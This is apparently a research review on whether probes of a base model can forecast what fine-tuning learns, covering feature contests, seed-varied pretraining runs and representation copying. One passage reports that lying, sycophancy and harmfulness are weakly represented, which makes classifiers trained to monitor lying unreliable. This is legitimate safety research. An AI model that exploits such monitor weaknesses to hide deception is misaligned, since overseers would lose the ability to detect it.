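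The 92.4% shows that features keep a fairly stable order when they compete in fine-tuning. It is not a forecast from the base model, because the fine-tuning strengths come from hundreds of fine-tuning runs. Relative extractability, the ratio that Lovering and colleagues used, had a similar limitation because it also came from training runs. Testing whether a frozen probe could have predicted the order requires comparing the probe strengths with the fine-tuning strengths.

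The order seems to hold beyond this kind of training. In tests on an earlier list of 21 features, the author trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. On pairs with clearly different strengths, the behavior always followed the same feature as the fine-tuned classifier. Models trained on preferences between pairs of answers also followed the same features. With six features at once instead of two, probes and fine-tuning only partly agreed.

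### Why a probe follows the feature that moves activations more

The author gives a short derivation of the probe's half of the result. Let m be the average activation over the whole grid, a the difference between the average activations of Spanish and English passages, and c the difference between those of code and prose. Each difference averages over both values of the other feature, so the other feature cancels out.

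Suppose the effects of the two features simply add. The average activation of Spanish code is then m + (a + c)/2, and that of English prose is m − (a + c)/2. A probe that compares the two class means uses their difference as its weights, w = a + c. It gives an activation h the score

w·(h − m)

and answers X if the score is positive. For an average passage of Spanish prose, h = m + (a − c)/2, so the score is

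½ (a + c)·(a − c) = ½ (‖a‖² − ‖c‖²)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, or how far apart Spanish and English passages lie. The score is positive if language separates the activations more than code does. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe follows language there too. The terms involving a·c cancel, so the result holds even if the two directions overlap.

One number per feature is enough because the margin is exactly the difference between two strengths, s = ½‖a‖² for language and s = ½‖c‖² for code.

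Suppose that language separates the activations by 8 units and code by 6, in perpendicular directions, and that the activations in each cell scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe's weights are then (8, 6). With this noise, its scores are also log-odds in nats.

| Passage | Position along language | Position along code | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
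| Spanish code (training, X) | 4 | 3 | 32 + 18 = 50 |
| English prose (training, Y) | −4 | −3 | −32 − 18 = −50 |
| Spanish prose (test) | 4 | −3 | 32 − 18 = 14 |
| English code (test) | −4 | 3 | −32 + 18 = −14 |

Language has an average strength of 32 nats and code has 18, a difference of 14 nats. Scores for individual passages vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10, but the probe would still classify about 92% of the test passages by language.

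Code loses to language here even though it is almost perfectly decodable. The formula from the first worked example gives an accuracy of 99.87% for a probe trained only to detect code and 99.997% for one trained only to detect language. If code competed with a feature whose separation was 4, code would win by 10 nats, and its probe accuracy would still be 99.87%.

Strength is therefore a margin between competing features, and the accuracy of a probe for one feature doesn't determine it.

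The derivation is exact only for a probe that compares class means. The study used logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights, which behaves similarly. Real features also don't add perfectly. Still, the measured activation differences described the probe strengths well, even for odd features such as the random string and text in capitals.

### Where the two rankings part

Across the 37 features, the passage probe's strengths and the fine-tuning strengths have a Spearman correlation of 0.63. With so few features, this is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8. For the margins of individual pairs, the Pearson correlation between the two methods is 0.52. The passage probe would have given a useful forecast of what fine-tuning learned, but its prediction of the winner in individual pairs would often have been wrong.

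On the earlier list of 21 features, the Spearman correlation was 0.87. It fell to 0.63 when the author added more planted marks and safety-relevant features, on which the two methods disagree most. The correlation therefore depends a good deal on the choice of features, and 0.63 is not a general estimate of how well probes forecast fine-tuning.

Planted marks tend to be much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations would suggest. The averaging in the passage probe probably explains part of this. Leetspeak changes nearly every token, so it moves the average a long way. The word "walnut" appears only once, and if it shifts a single activation by 10 units in a 200-token passage, the average moves by 0.05. Later tokens can also pick up information about the word, but the effect on the average may still be small.

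A fine-tuned model can weight some tokens more heavily than others. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and training can change which tokens it weights most. A model could learn to attend to "walnut" and ignore the other 199 tokens. The author suggests something like this but did not establish the cause.

Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI are among the weakest features. In probes, they mostly rank near the bottom at every layer, although harmfulness varies more in the middle layers. This is a bad sign for monitoring, because a classifier trained on imperfect examples of lying may learn almost any other feature that distinguishes those examples from the rest. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-relevant features became stronger in fine-tuning, and harmfulness gained the most.

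Other features rank differently depending on which layer is probed. Language is strong in the early and late layers but weak in the middle, while argumentative structure (whether a passage defends a thesis) is strongest in the middle.

### The token at which the model answers

Measuring activation differences at the answer position instead of averaging them over the passage raised their Spearman correlation with the fine-tuning strengths from 0.63 to 0.85.

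One plausible reason is that the fine-tuning loss applies at that token. Information from the passage has to reach that position to affect the answer, and the base model already carries some features there more strongly than others. An average over the passage also includes changes in the text's representation that the model never uses to answer the question. It therefore makes sense to base a forecast on probes at that token.

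The better result may depend little on the particular model, though. The author also compared the rankings from answer-position probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B with the fine-tuning strengths of Qwen3-1.7B. On a set of 100 pairs, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.89, while probes on averaged activations reached 0.65 to 0.71. So probes on other models predicted Qwen3-1.7B's fine-tuning about as well as measurements on its own activations did.

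A cross-model test like this would help interpret Mehri and Schütze's correlation of about 0.9. Here, it suggests that the ranking depends largely on the features and texts rather than the particular model. Other comparisons support this: between Qwen3-1.7B and four other models, rankings from passage probes correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 and rankings from fine-tuning at 0.82 to 0.92. These models come from different developers and have up to 32 billion parameters. They may all represent language strongly and lying weakly because they learned from similar text, in which case the forecast would still depend on how the models represent the features.

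The study also doesn't show amplification, because it doesn't follow any feature's direction through training.

### What a prompt can change

Instructions also affect fine-tuning. In one experiment, the training passages still confounded two features, but the author named a feature in the prompt, for example by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else.

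Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier toward it in the large majority of 1,326 tests, including most of those where the named feature had been losing. Naming some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, moved the classifier away from them, perhaps because they had little room to gain. In Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked even for lying.

The instruction came before the passage, so it could have changed how the model represented the passage, but the passage probe and the activations on the passage tokens barely changed. The author concludes that naming a feature changes the model's answer without changing how it represents the passage.

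This seriously limits forecasts from passage activations. Suppose two training runs use the same model, passages and labels, but one has a neutral prompt and the other has a prompt that names the weaker feature. If the passage activations are nearly the same in both runs, a forecast based on them will predict the same feature for both. If the fine-tuned models learn different features, that forecast is wrong for one of the runs. A probe at the answer position might do better, because the model has read both the instruction and the passage by then.

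*Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) makes this kind of control into a training method by fine-tuning models on instructions that specify which features to use and which to ignore. The models learn to follow such instructions in general, whereas the feature-strength experiments use an instruction to influence which feature a model learns from one ambiguous dataset.

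### More intense examples

The author also rewrote passages to make the losing feature more intense. In the lying passages, every sentence became an obvious falsehood. One such sentence attributes the tides to clockwork engines that an Emperor Neptune VII installed under the Atlantic in 1812. This kind of rewrite was possible for thirty-three of the features, but not, for example, for text already in all capitals.

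| | Passage probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the intensified feature | 0.22 nats | 3.7 nats |
| Shift in near-ties | not given separately | 6.7 nats |
| Changes of winner | 1 of 663 contests | 58% of near-ties |

In clear contests, where one feature led by 10 to 30 nats, the same feature also won in fine-tuning. In the contest between emotional tone and lying, the fine-tuned classifier learned tone. It still labeled the passage about Neptune "not emotional", by a margin of 5.6 nats, despite the passage's absurd claims.

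The probe's margin changed surprisingly little. The margin depends on how far the feature separates the activations, and one might expect a passage full of absurd claims to lie further from the truth than one with a single error. The averaged activations apparently barely reflect this difference, although the model can use it in fine-tuning. The extra information could be in particular tokens, or in a form that a linear probe on averaged activations misses.

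### Contests that a ranking can't explain

In most contests, the model learns the same feature whichever diagonal of the grid supplies the training data, as it would if each feature had one fixed strength. But when the model was fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood. When the training set paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. Sycophancy against hedging showed a similar reversal, as did a few other pairs.

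The reversals happened almost only in fine-tuning, as expected from the derivation. Using the other diagonal replaces c with −c, which changes the direction of the probe's weights but not the length of c, so the margin stays the same. The reversals were more common when the two features overlapped in activation space, but overlap didn't reliably produce them, and the author found no rule that predicted them.

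When two features were nearly tied, the model gave the same label to nearly every passage in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and used neither feature. In other runs, training again on the same data changed which feature the model relied on more. Forecasts can't be very accurate for near-ties, because the outcome depends partly on the random seed.

The researcher can also break the tie between features by adding counterexamples, such as Spanish prose correctly labeled as prose. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training set. Lovering and colleagues measured evidence as a share, so the percentages they found may not apply to datasets of other sizes.

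A stronger correction adds one of the two test cells in full to the training data and keeps the other for testing. Over the 663 pairs, this moved nearly every fine-tuned classifier toward the intended feature, usually by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifiers got the remaining cell right in 69% of cases. The correction failed systematically when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved lying and other safety-relevant behavior. The correction also did very little when the competing feature changed the entire text, as leetspeak does.

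### Doubts about AI-run experiments

An automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did part of this work, and the coding tool Claude Code did much of the rest. The author designed the experiments and wrote the post, which describes the project as slightly less rigorous than a progress report from midway through MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

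The author spent roughly 160 hours on the project and thinks the Redwood system may have made it slower than using Claude Code alone. The AI systems contributed almost no interesting ideas and often misunderstood instructions. To check the results, the author read the write-ups, ran an automated reviewer, and confirmed on a sample that the published code reproduced the main numbers, but didn't review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being right.

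After only spot checks, the author worries most about how the passages were made. A language model that writes lies on request may also write them in a recognizable style. The contest between lying and emotional tone would then measure that style along with falsehood, and a second model that checks only for lying and emotion might not detect it. Passage lengths also match in the test cells but not in the training cells. The list of features is inconsistent in at least one place, where it defines a feature as mentioning one city instead of another but then describes the alternative as not mentioning the city at all.

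These problems affect some results more than others. A stylistic flaw in the lying passages could change the rank of lying, but the probe and fine-tuning use the same passages, so the flaw alone would not explain why the two methods disagree. The improvement at the answer position is also fairly credible, because it appeared with probes on three other models. The exact strengths of the safety-relevant features and the explanations for individual reversals are less certain.

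### Predictive features and available ones

In all of these contests, both features predict the training labels perfectly, which is rare in ordinary data. Research on shortcut learning, in which models rely on a cue that works in training but fails elsewhere, distinguishes two reasons a model might prefer a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues) calls them predictivity (how reliably the feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily the model can extract the feature from the input).

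To vary the two independently, they generated data from a core feature and a shortcut. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, formed by adding the two features along separate random directions. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input by a constant.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it than on the core feature, even though it was right less often. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, and deeper networks relied on it more. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues measured this reliance relative to the best possible classifier, which also uses the shortcut somewhat because the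 shortcut is informative.

Their theory gives a simple condition for a small nonlinear network, under several approximations. Let α be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class mean from zero before amplification, so that a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. The network is biased toward the more available feature when

α₁μ₁ > α₂μ₂

where feature 1 has the larger α. For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28. The less reliable feature therefore needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of the other to attract this bias.

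The product αμ is half the distance between the class means in the input, so this condition, like the one for the mean-difference probe, favors the feature with the larger separation. In the theory, a linear network has no such bias, but the linear probes in the feature-strength study clearly favored the larger feature. The difference probably comes from the noise and the penalty on weights. Amplifying a feature in Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues' data also amplifies its noise, and a linear model can undo this by giving the feature a smaller weight. A strongly penalized probe can't easily give a faint feature the large weight it would need.

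They also tested the idea on photographs of birds in which the background partly predicted the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, an image classifier relied on it more than the best possible classifier would have. Making the bird larger, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's color improved accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted. Like the intensity experiments, these changes affected how easily the model could use a feature, but not which label the feature indicated.

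A probe on the base model can at best measure availability, because predictivity depends on the fine-tuning data. In the feature-strength study, every feature has the same predictivity, which is the most favorable condition for forecasting from a probe. But in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, BERT relied on word overlap even though it was the less predictive cue. A forecast for that dataset would need to weigh the difference in predictivity against the difference in availability, and the strengths of the 37 features don't show how much of one offsets the other.

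Two recent methods use information from training to look for shortcuts. *BEE Aware of Spuriousness* examines the geometry of a model's representations and how fine-tuning shifts its weights, so it doesn't rely only on held-out examples that expose the shortcut. Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models of about a billion parameters on data with known shortcuts, and fitted probes for the correct label and the shortcut at every layer during training. Repeating such probes could show when a planted word that is barely detectable in the original activations starts to become easier to detect relative to the feature it competes with.

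## 278 pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed

The experiments so far mostly concern which of a model's features fine-tuning will use. A developer choosing among several base models instead needs to predict which one will generalize best from the same fine-tuning data. Comparing models on a single task also holds task difficulty constant, a check that Mehri and Schütze's result lacked.

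Yang and Park made this comparison with 278 small transformers that had the same design and training data. The models differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Earlier work had already suggested that the pretraining seed matters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes five BERT models pretrained with different seeds, each fine-tuned 20 times. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores differed widely on test sentences like McCoy and colleagues' lawyer and judge, partly because of the pretraining seed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 more BERT models so that researchers could distinguish the effects of a training method from chance variation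 between runs. Neither project isolated the cause of the seed's effect. Yang and Park looked for it in the model's representation, the activations it produces for the things it has learned about.

### A map that the models never see

The setting is a modified version of one from Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. It contains 5,175 cities, of which 5,075 are real and 100 are invented. Each has two coordinates on a flat map, but a model sees only an arbitrary number for each city, in statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728". Seven geometric tasks, including distances and angles, generate these statements. To predict the answers, a model has to work out where the cities lie relative to one another. (Half of the training examples first introduce a few new places with explicit coordinates, then state relations that involve them.)

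Yang and Park fine-tuned on a task that was absent from pretraining. The model receives four cities and must give the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. If one line points east and the other north, the angle is 90 degrees, with a sign that depends on their order. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct.

The cities fall into two groups, the Americas and the rest of the world. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities come from the same group. The generalization test mixes the groups, so one line may lie in the Americas and the other in Asia, or a single line may connect cities from both groups.

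A model can learn the training examples well and still fail this test if its maps of the two groups aren't aligned. Suppose a model computes angles from an internal map that has the Americas rotated 30 degrees relative to everywhere else. Two lines within the Americas rotate together, so the angle between them is still right. But the angle between a line in Brazil and a line in India is wrong by 30 degrees. This error would not show up in the fine-tuning data. But pretraining mixed the two groups freely, so every run had the information it needed to build a single map.

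Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, and always giving the most common angle would be right 10%. Models that had never seen the two groups in the same statement scored up to 20%. Yang and Park therefore count a model as generalizing only if it scores above 20.5%.

### Similar losses, different outcomes

At the end of pretraining, the models' losses (average error in predicting the next token) were all within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, their scores on the mixed-group test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 runs, 216 did not generalize, 47 scored between 0.205 and 0.30, and 15 scored 0.30 or more. Below, "good runs" means these 15.

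The small differences in loss don't explain this spread. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and they correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the fully pretrained models, so the runs were already in nearly their final order at that point.

The fine-tuning seed also affects the scores, but less than the pretraining seed does. Yang and Park picked 43 pretraining runs at random and fine-tuned each with ten different seeds. The choice of pretraining run accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores. A perfect forecast of each run's average score would therefore correlate at about 0.86 (the square root of 0.74) with the result of one fine-tuning run, so a good forecast is still possible despite the variation between fine-tuning seeds.

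A developer can't get a good model just by reusing a lucky set of starting weights. Yang and Park paired the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A run's original score didn't predict how well its weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other weights. The results suggest that success depends on how the weights and data order interact, although individual results are noisy because each combination was pretrained only once.

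### Probing for the concept and probing for the answer

The task is about places on a map, so a city's position is the obvious concept to probe. Yang and Park gave each frozen model the start of an angle question containing one city. They fitted a linear regression to predict the city's coordinates from the layer-5 activations at the last digit of the city's number and at the comma after it. They scored the regression within each group, and also fitted it on one group and tested it on the other, which should show whether the model encodes both groups' coordinates in the same way.

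Neither score predicted generalization well. The correlations were at most 0.16 in absolute value, both for these scores and for other summaries of the representation's geometry, such as how many dimensions it fills.

This is surprising for the test across groups. It may be because R² has no lower limit, so a few runs with extremely bad fits could hide a relationship among the others. But good runs were also scarce among the models with the best geometric scores, and extremely low R² values wouldn't explain that.

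More likely, a model can encode the coordinates in a form that a regression can recover but that doesn't suit the new task. Park had trained models on one geometric task at a time and could recover the coordinates from most of them, although their activations differed greatly in directions the probe did not use. Park therefore warned that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

Yang and Park's other probe decodes the answer to the fine-tuning task. They gave each frozen model complete questions ending in an equals sign and took the activation at that sign, where the model would begin its reply. From this activation, a linear regression predicted the cosine and sine of the correct angle, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as neighbors. They fitted and scored this probe on within-group questions, so the forecast needs no mixed-group data. All 278 pretrained models were at chance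 when asked the questions directly.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with generalization | Good runs in the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate probes and other geometric summaries | At most 0.16 in size | 8–12% |
| Pretraining loss | −0.41 | 7% (2 of 27) |
| Answer probe | 0.32 | 26% (7 of 27) |
| Random choice | 0 | 5.4% on average |

Like Mehri and Schütze's probe, the answer probe predicts answers rather than a background concept. It also reads the position where activation differences best matched fine-tuning in the study of 37 text features. Yet its correlation is 0.32, far below the 0.87 to 0.92 that Mehri and Schütze reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because 70 kinds of fact probably differ from one another more than 278 copies of one model do, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. Still, a drop this large would be expected if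 the earlier correlation arose partly because some kinds of fact are harder than others.

### What the forecast is worth to someone choosing a model

Suppose a developer has all 278 models but can fine-tune only five. Five chosen at random include at least one good run about 24% of the time. If the developer draws the five at random from the 27 models with the highest answer-probe scores, the chance rises to about 81%.

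Each of those picks has only about a one-in-four chance of being good, and 8 of the 15 good runs lie outside the top tenth. The probe is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a developer who used it to choose a single run would usually choose one that isn't good.

Pretraining loss has the stronger correlation, but it's a poor way to find good runs. The 27 models with the lowest loss include two good runs, and 27 random models would include one or two. A correlation uses all 278 runs, most of which failed to generalize, so it can be moderately strong without helping to find the few that succeeded. The probe's advantage over loss is uncertain because the counts of good runs, 7 for the probe and 2 for loss, are small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two shares of good runs is −4 to 41 percentage points.

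Pretraining loss can also be a poor guide to fine-tuning results in larger models. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in their training objectives and data, not only in their seeds. For each pair, they predicted that the version better at next-token prediction would do better after fine-tuning. This prediction was right for only 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Predictions from their best single measure for each type of task were right for 70% to 77%. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that an OLMo-2 model with a pretraining loss of 2.71 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than one with a loss of 2.61.

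*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) is more encouraging. Using as few as three probing results, it predicted fine-tuned performance with 40% to 80% less error than a control baseline. But it predicted performance on data like the fine-tuning set, which is easier to predict here because most of the 278 runs learned the within-group task well.

A short fine-tuning trial may be a better guide than any probe. Accuracy on within-group questions after the first 4% of fine-tuning already ranked the runs roughly correctly. But like Lovering and colleagues' extractability scores, this measurement requires some fine-tuning of every candidate.

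### Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens the forecast

After ordinary fine-tuning, the median run answered 89% of new within-group questions correctly, and runs that never generalized did about as well on these questions as runs that did. Yang and Park argue that the non-generalizing runs reached this accuracy by reshaping their representations to fit the training data.

The changes in the models' weights support this. Across the 276 runs with suitable records, the total change during fine-tuning correlated with generalization at −0.40, so runs that changed more tended to generalize worse. The correlation was still −0.30 among runs that fully fit the training data, so the pattern isn't limited to runs that fit it poorly. Runs that generalized well and runs that generalized poorly differed mainly in how much the layers up to the fifth changed, and the fifth is the layer from which Yang and Park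 read the map. The sixth layer and the output head changed by similar amounts in both groups. This pattern resembles the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described.

An answer probe measures what a model's representation can support before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning then replaces much of that representation, the probe's score no longer describes the model being tested.

To examine this, Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the representation:

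loss = task error + λ · ‖h₅(x; now) − h₅(x; earlier)‖²

Here h₅(x; now) is the current model's layer-5 activation for the text x, h₅(x; earlier) is the activation from a saved copy of the same model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They replaced the saved copy with the current model at the start of each segment of training, so the representation could still change, but only slowly.

This penalty, called representation regularization, prevented poor runs from learning the task by reshaping their representations. Accuracy on within-group questions now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with generalization rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The answer probe's correlation with generalization doubled from 0.32 to 0.64, so the probe accounted for about 41% of the variance in generalization between runs, up from about 10%.

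Part of this improvement follows from the design, since training that barely changes the features is close to fitting a probe. But the probe score came from within-group questions and still predicted performance on the mixed questions in the generalization test, which doesn't follow from the penalty alone.

The figure of 0.64 applies only if a developer's fine-tuning will include such a penalty. The penalty also doesn't help a poor run. In a comparison of several versions, one poor run stayed between 0.06 and 0.09 throughout. Two good runs ended at 0.31 to 0.35 with the slowly moving target, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 after ordinary fine-tuning. These are final scores, and both runs had declined from their best by the end. The main results use each run's best score during fine-tuning, but stopping at that point requires mixed-group test questions, which a developer may not have. Both good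 runs got worse when the penalty strongly tied them to their original pretrained activations.

Regularized training can also serve as a test of the base model. Within-group accuracy after this training separated the runs that generalize from the rest with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the time, a randomly chosen run that generalizes had a higher accuracy than a randomly chosen run that doesn't. This test forecasts much better than the probe, but it requires fine-tuning every model.

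### Supplying the map

All of this evidence is correlational, and something else about a run could cause both a good representation and good generalization. Yang and Park therefore changed the representation directly.

In one experiment, the models received the true map. Throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, a linear layer trained along with the rest of the model turned each city's two coordinates into 128 numbers and added them to the activation at the last digit of the city's number, at the input of every layer after the first. Generalization rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When the coordinates were shuffled, so that each city consistently received another city's position, generalization stayed at 0.17, although the models still got 87% of within-group questions right. The improvement therefore depended on correct positions, not just on a consistent signal for each city. These models came from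 a separate version of the setup, with somewhat different pretraining tasks, so their scores can only be compared with one another.

True coordinates can help this much even though the coordinate probes failed to predict which models generalize better. The models in this experiment received the coordinates in one fixed form from the start of pretraining and had hundreds of thousands of steps to learn to compute with them. A coordinate probe doesn't test whether a model's later layers can compute with the coordinates. The experiment shows that a correct map is sufficient for good generalization when the model has learned to rely on it.

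### Copying a good run's representation

The other main intervention transfers a representation that one model learned by itself into another. Yang and Park used one of the three best runs as the teacher and two poor runs as recipients. They first continued each recipient's pretraining on ordinary statements, using the penalty from the formula above but with the teacher's layer-5 activations as the target. Then they fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with the same penalty. The table compares this method with several alternatives, some of them single runs.

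| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copy the teacher's outputs, then fine-tune | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Penalize changes to the recipient's own representation | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Copy the teacher's representation, then fine-tune without the penalty | 0.13, after a peak of 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Copy the teacher's representation and keep the penalty on | 0.28 | 0.27 |

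Training the recipients to match the teacher's next-token predictions made the predictions more similar but didn't help. Before this training, the recipients already agreed with the teacher on the most likely next token 81% of the time. Evidently, two models can make similar predictions and still differ in whatever matters for learning the next task.

The gain also mostly disappeared if fine-tuning continued without the penalty. The teacher scored above 0.40 without the penalty, so copying its layer-5 activations must have transferred only part of what made it score well. The rest may be in how its other layers use those activations.

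To check that the benefit depended on the teacher, Yang and Park copied each of 274 runs into the same poor recipient. The recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher had generalized under regularization. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the gains did not increase with the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21). This fits the idea that ordinary fine-tuning obscures how good the original representation was.

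Copying could even supply a connection missing from pretraining. Yang and Park pretrained some models on data in which no statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalized, nor did any of 25 runs from models that were then trained further on the missing kinds of statement. After copying from a teacher that had seen both groups together, one such model reached 0.32. In this setting, later training on the missing statements did not join the two maps, even though the model had the capacity for a single map.

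### The same experiment in Pythia

The copying experiment also worked in real language models, using the ten versions of Pythia-160M and the ten of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seeds. Most of these models come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025).

Yang and Park fine-tuned the models on facts about 400 invented people, each of whom lives in an invented city in an invented country. The training text gives everyone's city and every city's country, but it includes questions about which country a person lives in for only 240 people. They then tested the models on the same question for the other 160, which requires combining two facts. Guessing would score 0.05. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones.

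In the worst of the 160M models, copying a strong model's activations at layer 10 of 12 raised the score from 0.22 to 0.40. A penalty on changes to the weak model's own activations at that layer raised it only to 0.26. In two weak 410M models, copying at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one model's score from 0.28 to 0.47–0.56 and the other's from 0.37 to 0.48–0.55. The average score with copying was higher than the matching control's in all 24 combinations of layer, strength, teacher and recipient. In 22 of them, every run with copying scored higher than every control run.

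Copying earlier layers added little or nothing. Yang and Park first tried layers 8 and 12 of the larger model with stronger penalties, and copying never beat the control. They then moved to deeper layers and weaker penalties. They found the successful settings by searching, but the effect is consistent enough across those settings that the search probably didn't produce it.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten 410M models were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss during pretraining and unusual benchmark scores. If either of the weak recipients at that size was one of these, copying may have partly repaired a training failure instead of correcting ordinary bad luck. The 160M result doesn't have this problem because none of the models at that size were outliers of this kind.

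Van der Wal and colleagues' other findings suggest that standard concept probes would have trouble telling such models apart. They probed for seven linguistic properties, including part of speech and sentiment, and the results were largely stable across seeds. The Pythia experiments don't show whether an answer probe could forecast the differences on the two-fact questions, because they tested copying and not prediction.

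Yang and Park acknowledge that they found no single function of a pretrained representation that predicts how well a run will fine-tune. The interventions don't identify the important property either, because copying a teacher transfers everything in its layer-5 activations at once.

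## Following a base model's direction through training: backtracking and harmful requests

A more direct test than copying a whole layer is to take one direction from a base model and look for it in the fine-tuned model. Researchers have done this for backtracking (stopping partway through a chain of reasoning to try something else), harmful requests, truth and refusal.

Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning normally reuses a model's existing mechanisms. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers a known skill, such as counting one letter in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of the old skill, and a linear probe could still recover the old answers. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash,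 Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found that language models fine-tuned on mathematics kept track of entities in a text with mostly the same components as before, and that those components did it better.

### A direction that causes backtracking in only one of two models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and partway through they often write "Wait" and change course. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) looks for the origin of this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by distillation, fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on about 800,000 examples from a stronger reasoning model.

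Ward and colleagues had the distilled model reason through 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on this text. For each model, they took the average layer-10 activation 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over the text in general. The chosen tokens usually fall at the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector describes the model's state before it writes "Wait".

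They then added multiples of each vector to the models' activations as the models generated text. The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking crudely, by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". When they read the flagged sentences, about 83% were real examples of backtracking. Other changes to the activations, including vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem, had weaker effects, although random noise also produced some extra "Wait"s. The base model's vector did not work by directly making the word "wait" more likely, since projecting it onto the output layer gave no significant boost to "wait" or "but".

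The same vector had no visible effect on backtracking in the base model and a large effect after training. This meets the second half of the definition of amplification, an increase in a direction's effect on the output. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing because they suspect the direction represents a more abstract concept that the base model uses differently.

### Why a probe would probably have missed it

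The direction was a poor detector of backtracking. Activations pointed along it in many parts of the text, and the distilled model sometimes backtracked when it was absent or continued without backtracking when it was present. This evidence comes from case studies that did not measure accuracy, and a trained probe at the same layer might have done better than this direction, which was computed as a difference between averages. Still, ranking candidate directions by how well they classify sentences would have given little reason to pick this one.

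A direction can predict backtracking poorly and still have a strong effect on the output when used for steering. Suppose that activations vary along the direction with a standard deviation of 1 and are on average 0.3 higher just before backtracking. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only the position along this direction is right 56% of the time. Averaging over enough sentences still reveals the 0.3 gap. Steering can add 5 units instead of 0.3, which moves activations far outside their usual range and will change the output a great deal if the later layers respond to the direction.

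These numbers are only an illustration, but the experiments are consistent with the general pattern. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so Ward and colleagues suspected that the model combines several such signals before it backtracks. Fine-tuning probably changed how the later layers respond, which a probe at layer 10 does not measure.

A forecaster would also need labeled examples of backtracking. The base model doesn't backtrack, so Ward and colleagues used text from the finished reasoning model, which doesn't exist yet when the forecast is made. For distillation, a forecaster could use the stronger model's reasoning instead, because it is the training data and exists before the run. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so there may be no such text in advance.

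### What the base model does not supply

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's ability they could reproduce by steering its base model. In their hybrid, the base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, they use the reasoning model's activations to pick one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, and add a vector for that kind to the base model's activations. They trained the vectors to make the base model's next token match the reasoning model's.

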